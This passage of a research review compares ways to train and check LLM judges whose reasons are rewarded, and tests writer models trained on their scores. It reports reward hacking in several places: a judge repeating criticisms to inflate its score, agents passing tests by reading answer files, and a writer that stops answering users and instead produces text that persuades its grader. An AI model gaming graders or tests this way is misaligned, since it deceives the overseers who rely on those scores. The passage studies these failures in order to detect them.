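The verdict half of a gate is an exact check of this kind, so it accepts any correct letter, including one that the judge reached by preferring the neater email. Helff and colleagues' remedy was to change something that should not matter and require the answer to still hold. Swapping the order of the two answers tests for position bias in this way. Changing their layout would test for style bias, but another language model would probably have to reformat them without altering the content, which is the uncertain step in Su's test.

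### What each defence leaves open

Reference reasons make checkers much more accurate, but the graders in both Wahi's and Su's cases had them. Even when a checker has a reference for what to look for, it may still fail to distinguish a rationale that identifies the fault from one that merely uses similar words.

Wang, Liu and colleagues use one-to-one matching, which stops a judge from earning extra credit by repeating a criticism. The scoring rule enforces this, so the method is less error-prone than instructing the checker to look for repetition, as Wang, Wang and colleagues did. But a language model still decides whether two points match, so the vocabulary gaming in Wahi's case could remain possible.

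Wahi's attempts to improve a grader for code weakly support preferring rules to instructions. Four rounds of rewriting its scoring guide did not raise its agreement with reference scores on 54 code repositories. Making it write its reasons before its score raised exact agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. But it then matched the reference scores on only three more repositories than it had with the original prompt, and a model had produced most of those scores.

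The frozen probe in Chen and colleagues' method never reads the judge's argument, but the judge could still learn to write criteria that lead the probe to make mistakes in the judge's favor. Because the probe never changes, nothing would correct this weakness once the judge found it. Every grader in Haosen Wang's experiments was also frozen.

Updating the checker during training addresses that problem. Wang, Wang and colleagues compared a frozen MetaRM with one that they updated at every step. Each update used new rationales for the pairs that had human critiques, and the updated MetaRM then scored the remaining pairs. The frozen version became less accurate as the judge's writing changed, while the updated one stayed accurate. Verdicts improved only slightly with updating, from 54.9% to 55.5% average accuracy over seven benchmarks for a Qwen judge and from 62.7% to 63.6% for a Llama judge.

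The team measured the MetaRM's accuracy by its agreement with Gemini 2.5 Pro's comparisons, not with people's assessments. For the updates, GPT-5-mini compared the new rationales with the human critiques. If the judge learns to write rationales that GPT-5-mini wrongly scores highly, each update trains the MetaRM to make the same mistake. Updating keeps the MetaRM current with the judge's writing, but it can't make the MetaRM more reliable than GPT-5-mini, which supplies its training scores.

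A checker from another model family can catch some of the wrong answers that the first checker accepts. Haosen Wang took wrong answers that Qwen graders had accepted during training and gave them to a Llama model. Answers accepted by the weakest Qwen grader hardly affected the Llama model, but those accepted by the two stronger ones raised its h to between 0.07 and 0.36, so graders from different families share some weaknesses.

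Planted test cases can reveal cheating but don't prevent it. One of Wahi's contract suites accidentally contained a case whose reference answer treated a full stop as a serious violation. No honest review would have given that answer, but some agents passed all 47 cases because they found files containing the expected answers. Without access to those files, the same system passed 68.1% of the cases.

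A developer could adapt this idea to a rationale check by sometimes scoring a rationale against the reference for an unrelated pair. These mismatched rationales should almost always fail. If their pass rate rose during training, the judge would have learned wording that passes the check regardless of what the answers contain. The test would miss a judge that invents plausible faults specific to each pair.

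### Judges trained against their own checkers

Wang, Wang and colleagues' extended training run, in which the judge began repeating its criticisms, is the closest thing to a long-run test of a gated judge's checker. The run used both the comparison with human critiques and the MetaRM, but the judge still gamed the score. It is unclear whether the outcome gate was on.

Shorter runs with joint gates are more encouraging. Wang, Liu and colleagues tested their gated judges with a different checker from the one used in training, as did Lai and colleagues. Both groups found that the judges still gave better reasons than judges trained only on outcomes. If the gated judges had only learned the quirks of their training checkers, their scores from a different checker should have improved little. But checkers share some weaknesses, so the results don't rule out gaming that works on both. Checking for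 that would require people to grade samples of the passing rationales at intervals throughout a long run.

It is hard to say how long such a run should be. Haosen Wang's graders lost 30% of their resistance (h = 0.3) after roughly 13 to 49 steps, depending on the pairing. The gap in the train puzzles appeared at about step 250, and Su's model showed nothing unusual until about step 400.

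## Downstream tests: models trained with the judges' scores

If sound reasons make a better judge, then training a writer model on that judge's verdicts should also make a better writer. Lai and colleagues ran the most extensive test of this, starting with two existing judges whose verdicts were about equally accurate.

### Two judges with similar accuracy and opposite results

The two judges were RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B. In the audit, their verdict accuracy differed by at most a point on all three datasets, but RRM-32B's rationales failed far more often.

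Lai and colleagues used each judge to train a copy of Qwen3-8B on prompts from real chatbot users, with identical settings. A separate model had written a reference answer for each prompt. The trained model earned +1 if the judge preferred its answer to the reference and −1 otherwise. It also got −1 if its answer was too long. The limit was 60% longer than the reference for short references, tightening to 40% for long ones. This rule restricts padding but not formatting or tone.

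The reward rose steadily in both runs. With Qwen3-14B as the judge, the writer also kept improving on separate tests of conversation, science, maths, code and instruction following. With RRM-32B, the writer's average on those tests collapsed.

Lai and colleagues blame the collapse on the irrelevant cues that RRM-32B relied on. But the two judges also differ in size, starting model and training, so this comparison alone can't establish the cause.

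### Judges that differ only in their reward

Lai and colleagues trained their own judges, which allow a fairer comparison because the outcome-only and gated versions share a base model, data and settings. They trained a Qwen3-8B writer with each of these judges, and with each of the two untrained base models as the judge. The table gives the writers' average scores over eight benchmarks. Before training, the writer scored 53.9.

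| Judge's training | 8B judge | 14B judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1 | 59.1 |
| Outcome-only reward | 57.6 | 59.4 |
| Joint gate | 59.7 | 61.7 |

Writers trained with the gated judges scored 2.1 and 2.3 points higher than those trained with the outcome-only judges. Outcome-only training made almost no difference to how useful a judge was. It made the 8B judge's verdicts considerably more accurate on RewardBench 2, but the writer trained with that judge did slightly worse than the one trained with the untrained judge.

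The writer trained with the gated judge's scores did better than the one trained with the outcome-only judge's scores in 12 of 16 benchmark comparisons, tied in one and did worse in three. One of the three losses was at 8B on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. The gated judge's writer scored 26.9, compared with 30.3 for the outcome-only judge's writer and 32.0 for the writer before any training. At 14B, both judges' writers scored 31.6 on IFBench.

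With the gate, the score on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench rose from 47.4 to 51.5 at 8B but fell from 50.1 to 49.4 at 14B. The paper's discussion gives the 8B result as 75.4, which is the score for a maths benchmark in the same table. Lai and colleagues report one score per writer and benchmark, so chance could account for many of these differences. The similar average gain at both sizes is somewhat better evidence that the gate helps.

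### How well the F-Score predicts the writer's results

Lai and colleagues also compared each judge's test scores with the average performance of the writer it trained. Their F-Score, which counts a pair only if the verdict is correct and the rationale passes, had correlations of 0.92 to 0.96 with the writers' performance. Verdict accuracy had correlations of only 0.22 to 0.38.

They don't say how many judges these figures cover, but their description fits seven: the six in the table above and RRM-32B. Seven judges also reproduce five of the six published correlations to within 0.01, if the writer trained with RRM-32B averaged about 54.8. Recalculating the correlations for the other six judges gives a different picture:

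| Measure | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-Score, as published | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| F-Score, without RRM-32B | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Verdict accuracy, as published | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Verdict accuracy, without RRM-32B | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.65 |

Most of the apparent failure of verdict accuracy therefore comes from one judge, RRM-32B. A developer who chose it for its accuracy would have got a bad writer. Among the other six judges, the more accurate ones generally produced better writers. The F-Score still predicts writer quality better than accuracy does on all three datasets, but six judges built from two base models are too few to say by how much.

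### Chat benchmarks from two other teams

Wang, Liu and colleagues compared their own outcome-only and gated judges in the same way. They briefly trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen base model to follow instructions, then trained one copy with each judge. They tested the copies on Arena Hard v2, where a language model compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. Brackets show the reported uncertainty ranges.

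| Writer | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training with a judge | 12.61 | 41.12 |
| Outcome-only judge | 19.10 (17.5–20.9) | 62.00 (60.3–63.6) |
| Joint-gate judge | 21.22 (19.6–23.4) | 69.08 (67.5–71.0) |

The ranges overlap on hard prompts, so the gate's advantage there is uncertain. The seven-point gap on creative writing, where the ranges don't overlap, is the largest between an outcome-only and a gated judge in these writer averages. Training with the outcome-only judge still produced about three-quarters of the total improvement in creative writing.

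Wang, Liu and colleagues think the gate helps most with creative writing because these requests often contain requirements that are easy to overlook, such as a word limit or an element the story must include. A judge that looks for specific faults is more likely to notice when an answer misses a requirement. The ranges don't cover variation between training runs.

Chen and colleagues tested STEP-GRM, their judge with an additive reward, by using it to train a writer, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). The judge first picks the better answer in each of a fixed set of pairs, and training then makes the writer more likely to produce the preferred answers. They scored the trained writer by averaging three win rates from Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, another chat benchmark that a language model grades.

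The writer's average rose from 40.3 to 48.8 with the 8B version of STEP-GRM and to 46.9 with the 4B version. Skywork-RM, a reward model that returns only a score without reasons, raised it to 47.1, about the same as the 4B version.

This test did not include an outcome-only version of STEP-GRM, so it can't show whether checking the judge's local verdicts improved the writer. It was also a mild test of resistance to gaming, because the judge labelled a fixed set of answers. The writer couldn't try new answers on the judge and learn which ones it overrated.

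### High scores from misleading answers

A language model scores these chat benchmarks, just as one scores the answers in training. A model trained to raise one judge's scores may therefore have learned something that also raises its benchmark scores without improving its answers.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment that could expose this. They used GPT-OSS-120B's scores as the gold standard for answer quality and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce them. They then trained writer models with the smaller judges and had GPT-OSS-120B grade the writers' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

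Writers trained with judges that gave only a score soon earned nearly the maximum from their own judge, while their scores from GPT-OSS-120B fell. A larger judge delayed this but didn't prevent it.

Other judges reasoned before scoring. They were first trained to imitate GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning, then trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded them for scoring close to GPT-OSS-120B. Writers trained with the 4B and 8B versions earned high scores from GPT-OSS-120B as well. These writers improved slowly for about 700 to 1,000 steps, then much faster.

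One high-scoring writer, based on Llama 3.1 8B, had stopped doing what users asked, even though the scores alone suggested that the reasoning judges had succeeded. In the 100 or so answers the researchers read, it consistently produced text designed to convince the judge that its response deserved a high score. GPT-OSS-120B was still fooled when its instructions were rewritten to warn against this pattern.

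The same writer scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena Hard v2, ahead of Gemini 2.5 and just behind o3. GPT-4.1, which wasn't used in the training, graded the answers. A second writer, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, came close to o3 on both parts of the benchmark, also by misleading the grader. Changing the grader or switching from single scores to comparisons is therefore not enough to show that a writer's answers have improved. Writers based on two Qwen models didn't reach the same level on Arena Hard.

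The study also offers evidence on whether a judge's reasoning matters. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained some reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, without first having them imitate GPT-OSS-120B. A 4B judge trained this way agreed with GPT-OSS-120B's scores almost as well as a 4B judge that had imitated it (85.1 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement). Yet the writers trained with it scored well only when that same judge graded them. As with RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, judges with similar accuracy produced very different results in training.

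Liu, Yu and colleagues take this to suggest that supervising the reasoning process can be critical. But they trained the judge to imitate the final grader's reasoning, and the resulting high scores came from misleading answers. A judge that learns to reason like GPT-OSS-120B probably also picks up its blind spots, so the same answers fool both. This could also happen with a gate whose reference rationales come from a single model, as many of the rationales in Lai and colleagues' training data did.

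None of the judges in this study had a gated reward, so its findings don't show that the models trained with gated judges' scores were misleading anyone. But they do mean that the Arena Hard v2 results of Wang, Liu and colleagues need support from another kind of test, such as having people read the answers.

### Exact answers and model-graded answers

Lai and colleagues' results allow a partial check, because a program can score five of their eight benchmarks. Two are maths competitions with numerical answers, one has multiple-choice science questions, one runs code against tests, and IFBench checks instructions such as word counts. Language models grade the other three. Averaging the two groups separately gives:

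| Judge that trained the writer | Five exact benchmarks | Three model-graded benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None (writer before training) | 57.8 | 47.4 |
| 8B, untrained | 57.2 | 59.6 |
| 8B, outcome-only | 53.7 | 64.1 |
| 8B, joint gate | 55.4 | 66.8 |
| 14B, untrained | 56.0 | 64.4 |
| 14B, outcome-only | 55.8 | 65.2 |
| 14B, joint gate | 57.0 | 69.5 |

The trained writers beat the original writer only on the model-graded benchmarks, and every one of them did slightly worse on the exact ones. This could happen without the writers fooling the graders, because the training prompts were ordinary chatbot requests and Qwen3-8B was already strong at maths and code, which left the most room for improvement in conversation. Lai and colleagues call the losses an "alignment tax", the known tendency of such training to weaken some of a model's specialized skills.

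It is more useful to compare the gated and outcome-only judges on the exact benchmarks, where persuasive writing doesn't raise scores. Writers trained with the gated judges scored 1.7 points higher at 8B and 1.2 points higher at 14B. This is the best available evidence that a gated judge damages a writer's real abilities less, but the margins are small. At 8B, the 2025 maths competition contributed more to the lead than any other benchmark, and it has only 30 problems. The untrained 8B judge preserved the writer's scores on these benchmarks better than either trained 8B judge, but it improved the writer's conversation less.

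The F-Score also predicts results on some types of benchmark better than others. Across the six judges in the table, it correlates at 0.81 to 0.84 with the writers' model-graded scores but only 0.21 to 0.42 with their exact scores, depending on which dataset supplies the F-Score. Judges with better reasons clearly produced writers that other language models preferred, but it is much less certain that those writers became more capable.

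The exact scores do rule out a writer that had stopped answering altogether, like the one in Liu, Yu and colleagues' experiment. Such a writer could not have kept nearly all of its ability in maths and code, unless it still answered those questions and stopped answering only conversational requests.

### Reasons written after the verdict

A gate is supposed to help because sound reasons lead the judge to sound verdicts. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, tested whether the reasons need to come before the verdict. They used existing models as judges without further training and changed only the output format, asking for a critique before the verdict, after it, or not at all.

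The writers were two small Qwen models that answered medical and scientific questions. Each question had a list of criteria, such as whether the answer mentions a particular side effect. The judge marked each criterion as met or not, and the writer's reward was the weighted share of criteria marked as met. After training, GPT-OSS-120B graded the writers' answers to new questions against the criteria for those questions.

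Two writers, two judges and four test sets made 16 comparisons. Giving the verdict first had the best average score in 12 of them, including two ties. This is surprising if the written reasons are supposed to guide the verdict, since a verdict given first can't depend on a critique the judge hasn't written yet.

Nearly all of the benefit of verdict-first came with the weaker judge, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. With that judge, it was best in all eight comparisons and beat critique-first by an average of 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, it was best in four of eight, and the average difference was less than 0.001. When the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter writer, verdict-first was slightly better than critique-first on three test sets but worse by 0.035 on the fourth.

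Zhang and colleagues suggest that when a weak judge writes its critique first, a mistake in the critique can lead to a wrong verdict. With a stronger judge, it makes little difference whether the critique comes before the verdict, after it, or not at all. A judge that gives its verdict first may still do its checking internally.

The critiques also agreed with the verdicts more often when the verdict came first, in seven of eight settings, as one would expect if the reasons were made to fit. Checking only whether the reasons support the verdict would therefore favour post-hoc rationalization, but the gates for judges also compare the reasons with a reference or check whether the stated faults exist.

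Zhang and colleagues also replaced the yes/no verdict on each criterion with a score from 0 to 10. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, the scores were less accurate than the verdicts in all four settings, but training on them produced better writers in seven of eight comparisons. The accuracy measures for the two formats differ somewhat, so the drop may be partly an artefact. The scores produce fewer ties between answers, which gives GRPO more differences to learn from. A judge's usefulness in training therefore depends partly on how finely it separates answers, which neither verdict accuracy nor rationale quality measures.

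These results apply less directly to judges that compare whole answers. The judges here were given a list of criteria to check, whereas a judge making a pairwise comparison uses much of its rationale to work out what to check. In the landlord example, the list would already include whether the email requests a repair. A judge that has to notice the missing request without such a list may gain more from reasoning first.

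The experiment also does not show whether rewarding good reasons during training improves a judge's verdicts. It could, even if the trained judge gives its verdict first, because learning to find the decisive fault may change how the model reads the answers. A developer could test this by training writers with a gated judge and an outcome-only judge, each in verdict-first and reasons-first versions, and scoring the writers on tasks with exact answers.
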